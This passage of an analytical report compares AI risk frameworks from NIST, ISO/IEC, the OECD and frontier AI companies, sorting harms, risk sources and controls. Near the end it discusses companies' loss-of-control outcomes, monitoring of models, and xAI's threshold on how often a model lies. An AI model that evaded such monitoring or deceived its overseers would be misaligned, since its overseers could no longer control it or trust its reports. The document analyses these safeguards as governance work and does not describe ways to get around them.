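The second half of the framework lists actions for organisations under four functions: GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. Harms and characteristics appear in different places. Under MAP, organisations identify the foreseeable negative impacts of a system. Under one GOVERN item, they build the characteristics into their policies. Many of the MEASURE items correspond to individual characteristics, so an evaluator assesses safety under one item and explainability under another.

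MEASURE also refers back to the risks that an organisation has mapped. UC Berkeley noted that NIST's second draft had narrowed this item from all mapped risks to the most significant ones, and objected that it may be cheap and worthwhile to deal with lesser risks as well.

### Where the text connects a characteristic with a harm

NIST says the characteristics matter because neglecting them can increase both the probability and the magnitude of negative consequences. It says more about the connection to harm for some characteristics than for others.

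Safety is the characteristic most closely connected to harm, because a safe system is defined as one that does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. For validity, NIST says that deploying inaccurate or unreliable systems creates and increases risk, and that some failures do more harm than others. Privacy helps to safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity. Transparency is often necessary for redress after a wrong output has done damage, so it helps to repair harm as well as prevent it.

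Explainability has the loosest connection to harm. According to NIST, explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document, audit and govern, but these are all means to other ends. The section doesn't name any harm that an explanation would prevent. It also keeps the assumption from 2021 that people perceive risk because they can't make sense of a system's output.

The wording on explainability is inconsistent. One paragraph discusses "risk from lack of explainability", which makes the missing explanation a source of risk, while the next discusses "risks to interpretability", which makes interpretability the thing under threat. NIST had used both constructions in 2021 and never reconciled them.

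Elsewhere NIST correctly treats explanation and human oversight as controls that serve safety. Its section on safety lists clear information for deployers and explanations and documentation of risks among the things that make a system's operation safer. It also recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down or have people intervene. Two pages later, however, "explainable and interpretable" is a characteristic on the same level as "safe". Limited explainability has yet another role in an earlier passage on measurement, where NIST says that opaque systems make risks harder to measure.

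How much this matters depends on whether people use the text or only the list. The text says that the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, that some matter more than others in a given situation, and that risks of serious injury or death deserve the most urgent attention. Canca's car could keep its opaque energy optimiser under those rules. But NIST also says without qualification, in a box that highlights the main points, that accurate but opaque systems are undesirable. That would count against Robbins's cardiac-arrest software, which is both accurate and opaque.

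Suppose the hospital follows the framework with its triage model. Under MAP, it records that the model may leave a patient with sepsis in the waiting room. Under MEASURE, it tests the model's accuracy, and it buys a tool that displays the reasons for each score. It still lacks the number of wrong scores that nurses catch, which it needs to tell whether the tool helps patients. If that number rises from 30 to 40 out of 50, the hospital misses 10 patients a year instead of 20.

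In its account of the seven characteristics, NIST comes closest to asking for that number in the section on validity, where it says that measures of accuracy should consider how people and AI work as a team. The section on explainability has nothing comparable. A conscientious hospital would think to ask for the number anyway, but one working through the items to satisfy an auditor may not.

### The twelve risks of the Generative AI Profile

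In July 2024 NIST published a companion document, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), for systems that produce text, images and other content. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the profile identifies twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. *NIST AI 600-1*, a set of notes on the profile, lists all twelve. The table sorts them by role.

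| Role | Risks in the profile |
|---|---|
| Capability of the system, which becomes a risk source if someone misuses it | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities |
| Event: an output that may go on to hurt someone | Confabulation (false content that a model presents as fact); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Risk source in the way people build or use the system | Human-AI configuration; value chain and component integration |
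| Something to protect, where the harm is its loss | Data privacy; information integrity; information security; intellectual property |
| Harm | Environmental impacts |
| More than one role | Harmful bias and homogenization |

Some of these placements are debatable. An abusive image of a real person is an output, but it wrongs that person as soon as anyone shares it, so the event and the harm almost coincide. Information security is worth protecting mainly because of what people do with stolen information. "Harmful bias and homogenization" combines bias that is harmful by definition with a tendency for outputs to become alike, which might not hurt anyone.

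The list is mixed, since it treats a capability, a false sentence and damage to the environment as items of one kind. This is less troublesome than the mixing in the seven characteristics, because the list leaves out transparency, explainability and accountability, which belong to the response. Davis Wright Tremaine describes additional human review, documentation and greater management oversight as tools for dealing with the risks. Transparency is a control for one risk source, an opaque supply chain. The firm suggests that companies write transparency obligations into their contracts with suppliers, because the limitations of a purchased model or dataset may be unclear.

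Human oversight is the only control that could be reintroduced, through "human-AI configuration". As with "human oversight" in Leone de Castris's table, an organisation can't tell from the name alone what might go wrong, such as people relying on a system too much.

One explanation for the difference is that NIST wrote the two lists for different purposes. The characteristics describe a good system, and a system can be good in many different ways. The profile describes what can go wrong, so an item like "documentation" does not fit easily there. The mixing does the most damage when someone turns the characteristics into a list of risks by putting "not" or "lack of" in front of each one.

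### The framework in late 2026

NIST is revising version 1.0, according to a notice in the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). The notice explains that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST the task of removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks under the plan. Meanwhile, the agency has continued to build on the old version. In April, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure such as power and water, according to the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

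The Action Plan chooses what to delete from the framework by topic, but the topics have different roles. Workforce diversity is a control. GOVERN 3 has organisations prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce when they manage AI risks, and NIST says this is because diverse teams bring more problems to light. If that is the only reason, another practice that finds the same problems could replace this one, although people who value fair hiring for its own sake would not accept the exchange. Climate change is a harm and misinformation is an event that leads to harms, so neither can be replaced in this way. If the framework no longer mentions them, organisations lose a prompt to look for them.

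It is less clear how much text the order affects. The diversity wording is easy to find, in GOVERN 3 and in an item under MAP. Version 1.0 also has passages on harm to the planet and the energy that computing consumes, but NIST could decide that these are not about climate change. More of the Generative AI Profile could be affected, since its twelve risks include "information integrity" and "environmental impacts", but NIST describes the task as concerning the framework itself.

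The revised version may also have a new name. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers the same systems. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new title by the end of that month but still listed the framework as the "AI Risk Management Framework".

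NIST routinely separates threats from countermeasures in security. On 9 November 2026 it published a draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on AI systems) that focuses on agents (NIST, 2026). The taxonomy classifies attacks by criteria such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs. It describes the corresponding mitigations as methods for managing the consequences. This is close to the division between threats and means that Avižienis and colleagues used in 2004. The division is easier to maintain in security because attackers and safeguards are easy to tell apart.

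## ISO and the OECD: one word as objective, risk source and principle

NIST puts explainability and safety in one list of characteristics. ISO has separate lists of objectives and risk sources, and transparency is on both. The OECD includes transparency among its principles for AI but not among the harms that make an event an AI incident.

### Eleven objectives and seven risk sources

ISO's main guide to managing AI risk is ISO/IEC 23894, which it published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in February 2023. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), has the same text. The guide follows ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, clause by clause and adds advice about AI. Its annexes list common objectives and risk sources, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) reproduces in its blog post *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*. The rows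 of this table do not correspond to each other.

| Objectives | Risk sources |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Complexity of environment |
| AI expertise | Lack of transparency and explainability |
| Availability and quality of training and test data | Level of automation |
| Environmental impact | Risk sources related to machine learning |
| Fairness | System hardware issues |
| Maintainability | System life cycle issues |
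| Privacy | Technology readiness |
| Robustness | |
| Safety | |
| Security | |
| Transparency and explainability | |

Transparency and explainability is the only objective whose absence is listed as a separate risk source. A lack of AI expertise would fit that list just as well, since teams that don't understand a model make mistakes with it.

The list of objectives mixes different kinds of item even without this overlap. Safety, fairness and privacy are things people want to protect. AI expertise is a means, because a hospital's patients would lose nothing if it replaced its data scientists with another way of keeping its models accurate. "Environmental impact" isn't an objective as worded, since organisations presumably want less of it.

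Peter Deussen, a standards officer at Microsoft in Germany, edited the guide. His slide deck for an ISO/IEC workshop, *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022), puts both lists on one slide, with the eleven objectives under the heading "AI Risks Are related to" and the seven sources under "Caused by". Read together, the lists imply that a lack of transparency is one cause of risks related to transparency, which is close to circular. "Related to" is also vaguer than "objectives", because a risk could be related to transparency either by threatening it or by resulting from its absence.

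Transparency has further roles in the body of the guide. ISO/IEC says opaque systems can affect how people perceive an organisation, and separately mentions risks to the organisation's own knowledge. It also cites concerns about opacity as one reason for managing risk project by project.

In its most useful passage, ISO/IEC suggests that the people whom AI systems affect can help "identify the goals and describe the means" for making a system more transparent, and that organisations can tailor their reports to regulators, business owners or the people who evaluate a model's risks. These audiences need different information because they use it differently. An organisation that works only from the list in the annex has no reason to consider who the transparency is for.

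### The formal defence

ISO can defend putting the same term in both lists. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), a later standard on AI management, defines an objective simply as a "result to be achieved". The result may be strategic, tactical or operational, and nobody has to want it for its own sake. The defence then runs as follows:

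1. An organisation may adopt transparency as an objective.
2. Anything that makes it uncertain whether the organisation will achieve transparency is then a source of risk.
3. A lack of transparency can also make other objectives, such as safety, less certain.
4. So transparency can be an objective while its absence is a risk source.

The same word can name both an objective and a risk source without contradiction, because these terms describe how one thing relates to another. For example, a company may aim to hold plenty of cash, and a shortage of cash may also endanger its payroll.

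The defence works well if the lists are prompts for a discussion. Pairing each of the seven sources with each of the eleven objectives gives 77 combinations, such as a high level of automation endangering accountability. Only one of them, a lack of transparency endangering transparency, is circular, and even that pair makes sense if the two terms refer to different things. For example, the supplier of the hospital's triage model might keep secret how the model works (the risk source), which would stop the hospital from keeping its promise to tell patients why they waited (the objective).

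But the defence does not help the hospital decide which objectives matter most. If complete documentation and patients' survival are both results to be achieved, the definition of risk applies to both in the same way. ISO leaves the ranking to the organisation. In the process Deussen describes, an organisation identifies its assets and their value to itself, individuals and society, then looks for risk sources, potential outcomes, controls and consequences. A hospital that did this carefully would record its patients' health as valuable and would probably notice that transparency helps protect it.

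It might not do so carefully, since ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance and contains no requirements. Deussen also notes that the guide covers risks to the organisation, which considers effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing those risks. ISO/IEC warns in the guide that some standards count only negative outcomes as risks while others also count positive ones, and that the difference often confuses people who try to follow them.

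### Transparency as a control in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, the later standard on AI management, was published in December 2023. Unlike the guide, it sets requirements for the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. Its Annex C repeats the guide's lists of objectives and risk sources. The table of contents in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024), an identical national edition, has the same eleven objectives and seven risk sources, with transparency among the objectives and lack of transparency among the risk sources.

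ISO/IEC 42001 also makes transparency a control. Annex A lists the controls, and Annex B explains how to implement them. One group of controls, "Information for interested parties", covers documentation for users, external reporting and the communication of incidents. Another group covers technical documentation and event logs. A hospital that reads all three annexes therefore finds transparency listed as an objective, lack of transparency as a risk source, and documents that provide transparency as controls.

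The annexes differ in status, which makes this less confusing. Annexes A and B are normative, meaning they are part of what the standard requires, while Annex C is only informative. An organisation must also write a "statement of applicability" listing the risks it has identified and the controls it needs, and justifying the inclusion or exclusion of each control. It can therefore leave out a transparency control if it has a good reason, much as Canca would allow.

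The justification then needs to be specific enough to test. If the hospital writes that nurses need to see the reasons for each score to catch wrong scores, an auditor can ask how many they catch, but if it writes only that it displays the reasons "to support transparency", nobody can tell whether the control works. ISO/IEC warns in its definition of a control that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect.

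The standard's introduction sensibly adds that a lack of transparency can call for different safeguards if it raises concerns that did not arise when people did the task in the traditional way. To apply this test, the hospital would compare its model with the nurse who used to sort patients and could explain to a doctor why someone was still in the waiting room.

NIST has matched its own framework, item by item, with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Four of the matches are relevant here.

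| Item in NIST's framework | Parts of ISO/IEC 42001 that NIST matched with it |
|---|---|
| Explaining the model and interpreting its output | Data provenance, deployment, technical documentation, information for users |
| Human oversight | Processes for responsible development, technical documentation, information for users |
| Fairness and bias | Assessing impacts on individuals and groups, assessing impacts on society |
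| Risks associated with transparency and accountability | Risk assessment, both kinds of impact assessment, objectives for responsible development and use, data for development |

NIST matched explanation and oversight with things organisations do, and fairness only with assessments of what happens to people. This is roughly the division between means and ends that the seven characteristics in its framework lack. The division probably wasn't deliberate, since NIST was only looking for clauses on similar topics. The entry for transparency and accountability is again the hardest to place, because NIST matched it with impacts and objectives but not with the group of controls on information for interested parties.

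### What changes when risk means harm

If risk is instead the probability and severity of harm, as in Guide 51 and the EU's AI Act, the eleven objectives don't belong in one list. This table sorts them using a broad definition of harm that includes damage to people's rights.

| Objectives | Role when risk means harm |
|---|---|
| Safety, privacy, fairness, environmental impact | Something to protect, so its loss or damage is a harm |
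| Security, robustness, maintainability, quality of data, AI expertise | A means, so its absence is a risk source |
| Accountability, transparency and explainability | Mostly a means, but its absence can be a harm when somebody is owed an answer |

Some of these placements depend on the definition of harm. Privacy and fairness would drop out of the first row under Guide 51's narrower definition, but they stay in it under the AI Act.

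The harm-based definition is close to a special case of ISO's. If an organisation follows ISO 31000 but considers only bad outcomes, and its only objectives are to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, its risks will be much the same as those under the AI Act. The important difference is that the hospital chooses its own objectives under ISO 31000, while legislators have already chosen them under the Act, so under the Act the hospital cannot offset a danger to its patients with better paperwork.

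The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard on 12 February 2024 and ISO/IEC 42001 on 13 March 2026, both without modification. The European editions therefore keep the original definitions and both lists, which leaves the difference unresolved. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk even more broadly than ISO 31000, as the "effect of uncertainty", without mentioning objectives. ISO/IEC acknowledges in a note that definitions of risk can vary across sectors and industries.

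A document adopted by CEN becomes a harmonised standard under the AI Act only if the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard may then presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European committee on AI standards has been drafting a separate standard on risk management for the Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a standard that let each provider choose its own objectives would not be enough.

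Besides a risk assessment, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an "AI system impact assessment", a formal process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. A provider that already uses the standard could keep it, record harms in the impact assessment, and use the seven risk sources to look for their causes.

### The OECD: principles and harms in separate fields

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) breaks them down into fourteen labels. Safety, privacy, fairness, human rights, human autonomy, democracy, inclusive growth and environmental sustainability are mostly things to protect or promote. Transparency, explainability, accountability, robustness, digital security and data governance are mostly means of doing so. The list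 mixes the two kinds. Data governance, for example, comes straight after privacy, which it helps to protect.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is much closer to a list of harms. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define it as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four classes of harm:

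- (a) injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, workers' rights or intellectual property
- (d) damage to property, to the environment or to communities

An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The definition came from a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The four classes of harm do not include robustness, transparency, explainability or accountability, so a system's opacity alone does not count as an incident.

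When the triage model scores a patient too low and the hospital then misses them, the case is an incident if the delay injures the patient. The 30 errors that nurses notice in time are hazards, because Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. Safety engineering uses "hazard" more narrowly, to mean a risk source.

The four classes include some things that aren't harms. A power cut is an event that may injure nobody if every hospital's generators start in time. Perset and Aranda also place misinformation and hate speech in class (c) as intangible harms, although a false article that nobody believes does little damage. In an annex they use "harm" for both potential and actual harm, which blurs their distinction between hazards and incidents.

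The 2025 reporting framework specifies what a person reporting an incident should record. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources and kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the resources, and the other 19 add further details. Only seven are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. Associated AI Principles are recorded in a separate, optional field.

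The hospital might fill in some of the fields like this after missing a patient with sepsis:

| Criterion | Status | The hospital's entry | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Mandatory | Failure to act; overreliance | Cause |
| Type of harm | Mandatory | Physical | Harm |
| Quantification of harm | Optional | One injury | Harm |
| Associated AI Principles | Optional | Safety, robustness, explainability | Mixed |
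| Actions taken | Optional | Mitigation: a second reader for low scores | Control |

The mixed list of principles causes few problems here because reports list principles and types of harm in separate fields. A researcher could compare the injuries in reports labelled "explainability" with those in other reports. That would be impossible if people entered "lack of explainability" as the type of harm, because a report would no longer show whether anyone was hurt.

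Yet the same document returns to the old wording in an annex on the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, where Perset and colleagues write of "specific risks that are typical of AI, such as bias, explainability and robustness". Unlike bias, explainability and robustness are desirable, so the phrase must be shorthand for the lack of them. This passing remark does not affect what anyone has to report, but it suggests how easily people fall back on the shorthand, even when they have just designed a form that separates principles from harms.

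### When a missing explanation is an incident

Class (c) is the one place where a missing explanation can count as a harm in itself. Take the bank that refuses a loan on sound grounds and then ignores the applicant's request for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. Under the OECD's definition, its silence is an incident if three things are true:

- The law obliges the bank to explain its decision.
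- The obligation exists to protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights.
- The development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to the breach, at least indirectly.

If Article 86 covers the system, the bank has the obligation. Its purpose is also fairly clear, because the article refers to fundamental rights. The causal link is the weakest part, because the model worked properly and an employee failed to answer a letter. The bank may have the duty only because it used an AI system, but if that were enough to establish the link, a letter lost in the mail could also be an AI incident. The link is much closer if the bank didn't answer because nobody there could work out what part the model had played in the decision.

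Perset and colleagues cover something like this case. They list "failure to comply with legal frameworks", where the system works as intended but breaks the law, as one way a system can relate to an incident. A breach of the law can therefore be a cause in one field of the report and a harm in another. In their example, the cause and the harm are distinct, because a system fails to comply with data protection law and so violates its users' privacy. In the bank's case they are the same event, because the breach is withholding the explanation and the harm is that the applicant doesn't get it.

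If another bank did the same thing in a country with no right to an explanation, there would be no incident unless the lack of an explanation violated human rights. Perset and Aranda accept such differences and want each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards it will address. This is reasonable for regulators, but it complicates statistics, because a country that passed a right to an explanation could see its count of AI incidents rise the next day even if no bank had changed how it treated anyone.

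Their definition is also wider than the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", on which they partly modelled it. It adds labour and intellectual property rights, and it covers any applicable law instead of only EU law. Perset and Aranda note that training a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright, so an incident can occur before anybody uses the model. A "serious AI incident" in this class requires a serious violation or breach, which helps exclude trivial cases. A single unanswered letter would hardly qualify, but Perset and Aranda allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, so a bank's failure to answer 10,000 letters might.

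### Labels and themes in the incident monitor

The OECD also tracks incidents in the news through its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 18,935 entries in November 2026, with separate fields for AI principles and types of harm. Language models fill in these fields. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters out news events that seem irrelevant, GPT-4o determines whether the rest are incidents or hazards, and o3-mini writes the summary and the labels from up to three articles.

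Sixteen entries from 9 and 10 November 2026 give an idea of how well the separation works. Ten have "Economic/Property" as a type of harm, four have "Human or fundamental rights", and none has a physical harm. Four carry the principle "Transparency & explainability", which refers to different things in different entries:

- Criminals in Serbia used AI-generated influencers to sell goods that did not exist.
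- Fraudsters in Turkey imitated the writing style of people whose WhatsApp accounts they had hacked, and asked their contacts for money.
- The Bulgarian ombudsman, Velislava Delcheva, opposed a proposed law under which an automated system would trigger reviews of disability decisions.
- Employers in the United States asked some workers whom they had replaced with AI to return, and many of the workers wanted to know more about how the company used AI.

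In Serbia and Turkey, the label seems to mean that victims didn't know they were looking at AI-generated content. In Bulgaria, it refers to a safeguard that Delcheva wants before the system goes into use, and in the United States to a condition that workers set for coming back. All four entries also list an economic harm, which is much easier to interpret. In the Bulgarian entry, for example, people could wrongly lose their rights and payments, and the monitor records this separately from the lack of transparency.

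The labels are inconsistent. One entry concerns a man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. Like the scammers, he deceived people with AI-generated material, but the entry is labelled "Accountability" and "Robustness & digital security" instead of transparency. A count of "transparency incidents" would therefore depend partly on how o3-mini assigned the labels.

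The harm labels have problems too. An entry about Microsoft's opposition to a ban on Chinese components for data centres lists two principles but no type of harm, although the reporting framework requires one. The explanation for another entry describes 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as a violation of labour rights, without naming any law that the airline broke. Job losses are an economic harm whether or not the cuts are legal, so class (c) was unnecessary. Sixteen entries are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

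The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 thematic clusters and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others intermittent attention. The themes named in the abstract are synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. These are also mixed, since a cyberattack is an event while health is something to protect, but none is a control like documentation or human oversight.

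That is partly because journalists report events, and a model can be opaque for years without anything happening that they would write about. The trends therefore can't establish that opacity is harmless. If a journalist learned of the 20 patients whom the hospital missed, the monitor would probably count the story under health. But there would be no story, and so no entry in the monitor, if nobody could tell that the model had scored those patients too low.

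## AI companies' frameworks: capabilities, behaviour and outcomes

Incident monitors record harms and near misses after they happen. The companies that build the most powerful AI models also want warning of disasters that have never happened, such as someone starting an epidemic with a chatbot's help, so most of them track what their models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that most of the policies set capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the company would need new safeguards.

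These policies separate controls from dangers better than NIST's characteristics do. All twelve provide for accountability, for example, but OpenAI, Meta and xAI treat it as part of their response to risk and don't list a lack of it as a danger alongside biological weapons. Company frameworks instead mix capabilities (what a model can do), behaviours or "propensities" (what it tends to do), threat scenarios and outcomes. Capabilities and behaviours are both properties, since a model can have them without hurting anyone.

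Five frameworks show the range of approaches: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

| Company and version | Unit it tracks | Link to harm | Link to safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Capability | A stated risk for each threshold | Stated safeguards for each threshold |
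| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Capability, at two levels | The levels mark significant and critical risks | Each level triggers assessment and mitigation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Capability in earlier versions; now mainly overall risk | Risk Reports | A roadmap of safety work |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Outcome, then threat scenario, then capability | The framework starts from the outcome | The level of risk determines the mitigations |
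| xAI (June 2026) | Capability and behaviour | Four domains of risk | xAI must find the risk acceptable before release |

### Thresholds of capability

OpenAI tracks three capabilities: helping with biological and chemical work, helping with cyber operations, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold, and a table lists the risk and the safeguards for each threshold in separate columns. For instance, a model reaches the High biological threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The risk is that terrorist attacks become more frequent. OpenAI must secure the model against theft and protect it against misuse before releasing it.

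OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm, and there must be tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to prevent it once it has begun.

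OpenAI's risk column does not always contain a harm. It mentions millions of deaths at the Critical biological threshold, but no injury or loss at the High threshold for AI research. A model reaches that High threshold when it is as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. OpenAI describes this as a milestone by which it should have made progress on safety and security, because AI research may be starting to accelerate. A warning at that point is reasonable, but it is a warning about a further capability. OpenAI adds only at the Critical threshold for AI research that progress could outrun its oversight and threaten human control of the system, and even there it does not specify the resulting damage.

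Google DeepMind also starts from capabilities. Its framework has "Critical Capability Levels" and, since April 2026, lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation, because the risk is already significant. With only one level, a company might do little until a model crossed it. Google DeepMind (2025) says, however, that it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, and that it decides explicitly whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

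Anthropic began with the same design. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) paired capability levels with required mitigations, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic also committed to pausing if it could not put the mitigations in place in time. Under one of the earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the model had crossed a threshold and the required safeguards were ready.

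Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and puts its notes on AI Safety Levels in an appendix. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new design's fundamental principle and says the change broke promises many people had relied on. Unlike a single threshold, a Risk Report can cover a whole chain from capability to harm. But a flexible policy makes it harder for outsiders to predict which safeguard a given capability will trigger.

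The roadmap adds means objectives. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both may be worthwhile, but Anthropic could achieve them without making anyone safer. It would have to show in its Risk Reports that they helped.

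### From a cyber threshold to damage

Several steps separate the capability in a cyber threshold from a harm. Roughly, a model crosses OpenAI's High threshold if it can carry out an entire cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Meta describes how attackers could then use such a model to break into an organisation with security typical of its kind, much more cheaply than before, and steal its data or hold it to ransom. The capability is a property, its availability to criminals is a risk source, and the break-in is an event. The harms are the organisation's financial losses and, if it is a hospital, the worsening health of patients while its systems are down.

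To see where safeguards take effect, suppose that criminals attack 100 hospitals a year, one attack in ten succeeds, and each successful attack costs the hospital $2 million. A new AI model then makes attacks cheaper, so the number of attempts rises to 400 a year.

- Before the model: 100 attempts × 0.1 × $2 million = $20 million
- With the model and no safeguards: 400 × 0.1 × $2 million = $80 million
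- If the developer's safeguards stop 270 of the 300 extra attempts: 130 × 0.1 × $2 million = $26 million
- If hospitals use the model to repair their own software, and only 3% of attacks succeed: 400 × 0.03 × $2 million = $24 million

The model's capability is the same in the last three cases, but the damage differs by a factor of more than three. Once a model passes the threshold, the developer therefore needs the other numbers to estimate the damage. Meta similarly plans to study how much a cyber capability helps attackers and defenders, and to consider giving defenders access on special terms.

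OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical cyber threshold. *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

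The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at this point until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI described a partial halt. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and let some work on Astra continue under stricter security. It isolated that work from the internet and other networks, and monitored every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The threshold was not the only reason for these measures, as OpenAI also cited a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Still, a capability test helped trigger expensive controls before anyone had used Astra to attack a hospital.

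### Meta starts from outcomes

Meta works in the opposite direction. Meta built its first framework, in 2025, around catastrophic outcomes, and the 2026 version keeps that design. It has four steps:

1. Choose the catastrophic outcomes that the company must try to prevent.
2. Work out threat scenarios, which are causal paths that could lead to each outcome.
3. Identify the capabilities and tendencies that would enable a model to contribute to each scenario.
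4. Test whether a model has them.

Meta puts outcomes before capabilities because outcomes change more slowly. A company that tracks an old list of dangerous capabilities may overlook a new one that leads to the same disaster.

Meta's approach differs less from OpenAI's than it appears to, because in practice Meta also tests capabilities. In one of its cyber tests, a model attempts simple hacking puzzles ten times each. If the chance of at least one success is below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower. Meta uses training compute only to help decide which models count as frontier AI. OpenAI also credits Meta's first framework with informing its five criteria, and the two companies' lists are now very similar.

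Where a company starts still affects which risks it notices. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern breaking into computer systems. Meta starts from large financial losses and so includes a scenario that OpenAI's thresholds leave out, in which criminals use a model to run fraud on a huge scale. The model might manage tens of thousands of fake accounts, win victims' trust over weeks of conversation and launder the proceeds, and victims could lose their savings without any hacking.

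OpenAI makes the automation of AI research one of its three main categories, whereas Meta treats it as an enabling capability in a scenario where new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta's version better explains why a model that is good at research is a concern.

Not all of Meta's outcomes are harms. Its chemical and biological outcomes are the spread of existing weapons and the development of new ones, which are sources of risk until someone uses the weapons. Its two loss-of-control outcomes are Meta losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor the model in operation. These are failed controls, which are further from injury, since nobody would be worse off if monitoring broke down for a week and the model behaved well throughout.

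Meta acknowledges that it has treated loss of control differently. It argues that many routes to disaster pass through the same few failures, whereas the disasters themselves are hard to foresee. It assumes that loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, because a system that nobody can control would at some point stop working as intended. Watching for those failures is sensible, just as the hospital would want to know that its second reader had stopped reading. But the table heading "Outcome" now covers both mass casualties and a broken monitor, so a reader has to remember that Meta wants to prevent a broken monitor because it could lead to mass casualties.

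Meta's 2026 version also lowered the threshold for a high rating. A model now qualifies if it would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whereas previously it had to be uniquely enabling. A high rating now leads to deploying the model with mitigations instead of not releasing it, and a critical rating leads to developing it with mitigations instead of stopping. The framework therefore now depends more on whether the mitigations work.

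### An honesty score in place of loss of control

xAI, which changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), took the shortest route from a property to a catastrophe. In its previous framework, xAI (2025) gave one criterion for accepting the risk of losing control of a model: the model had to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK.

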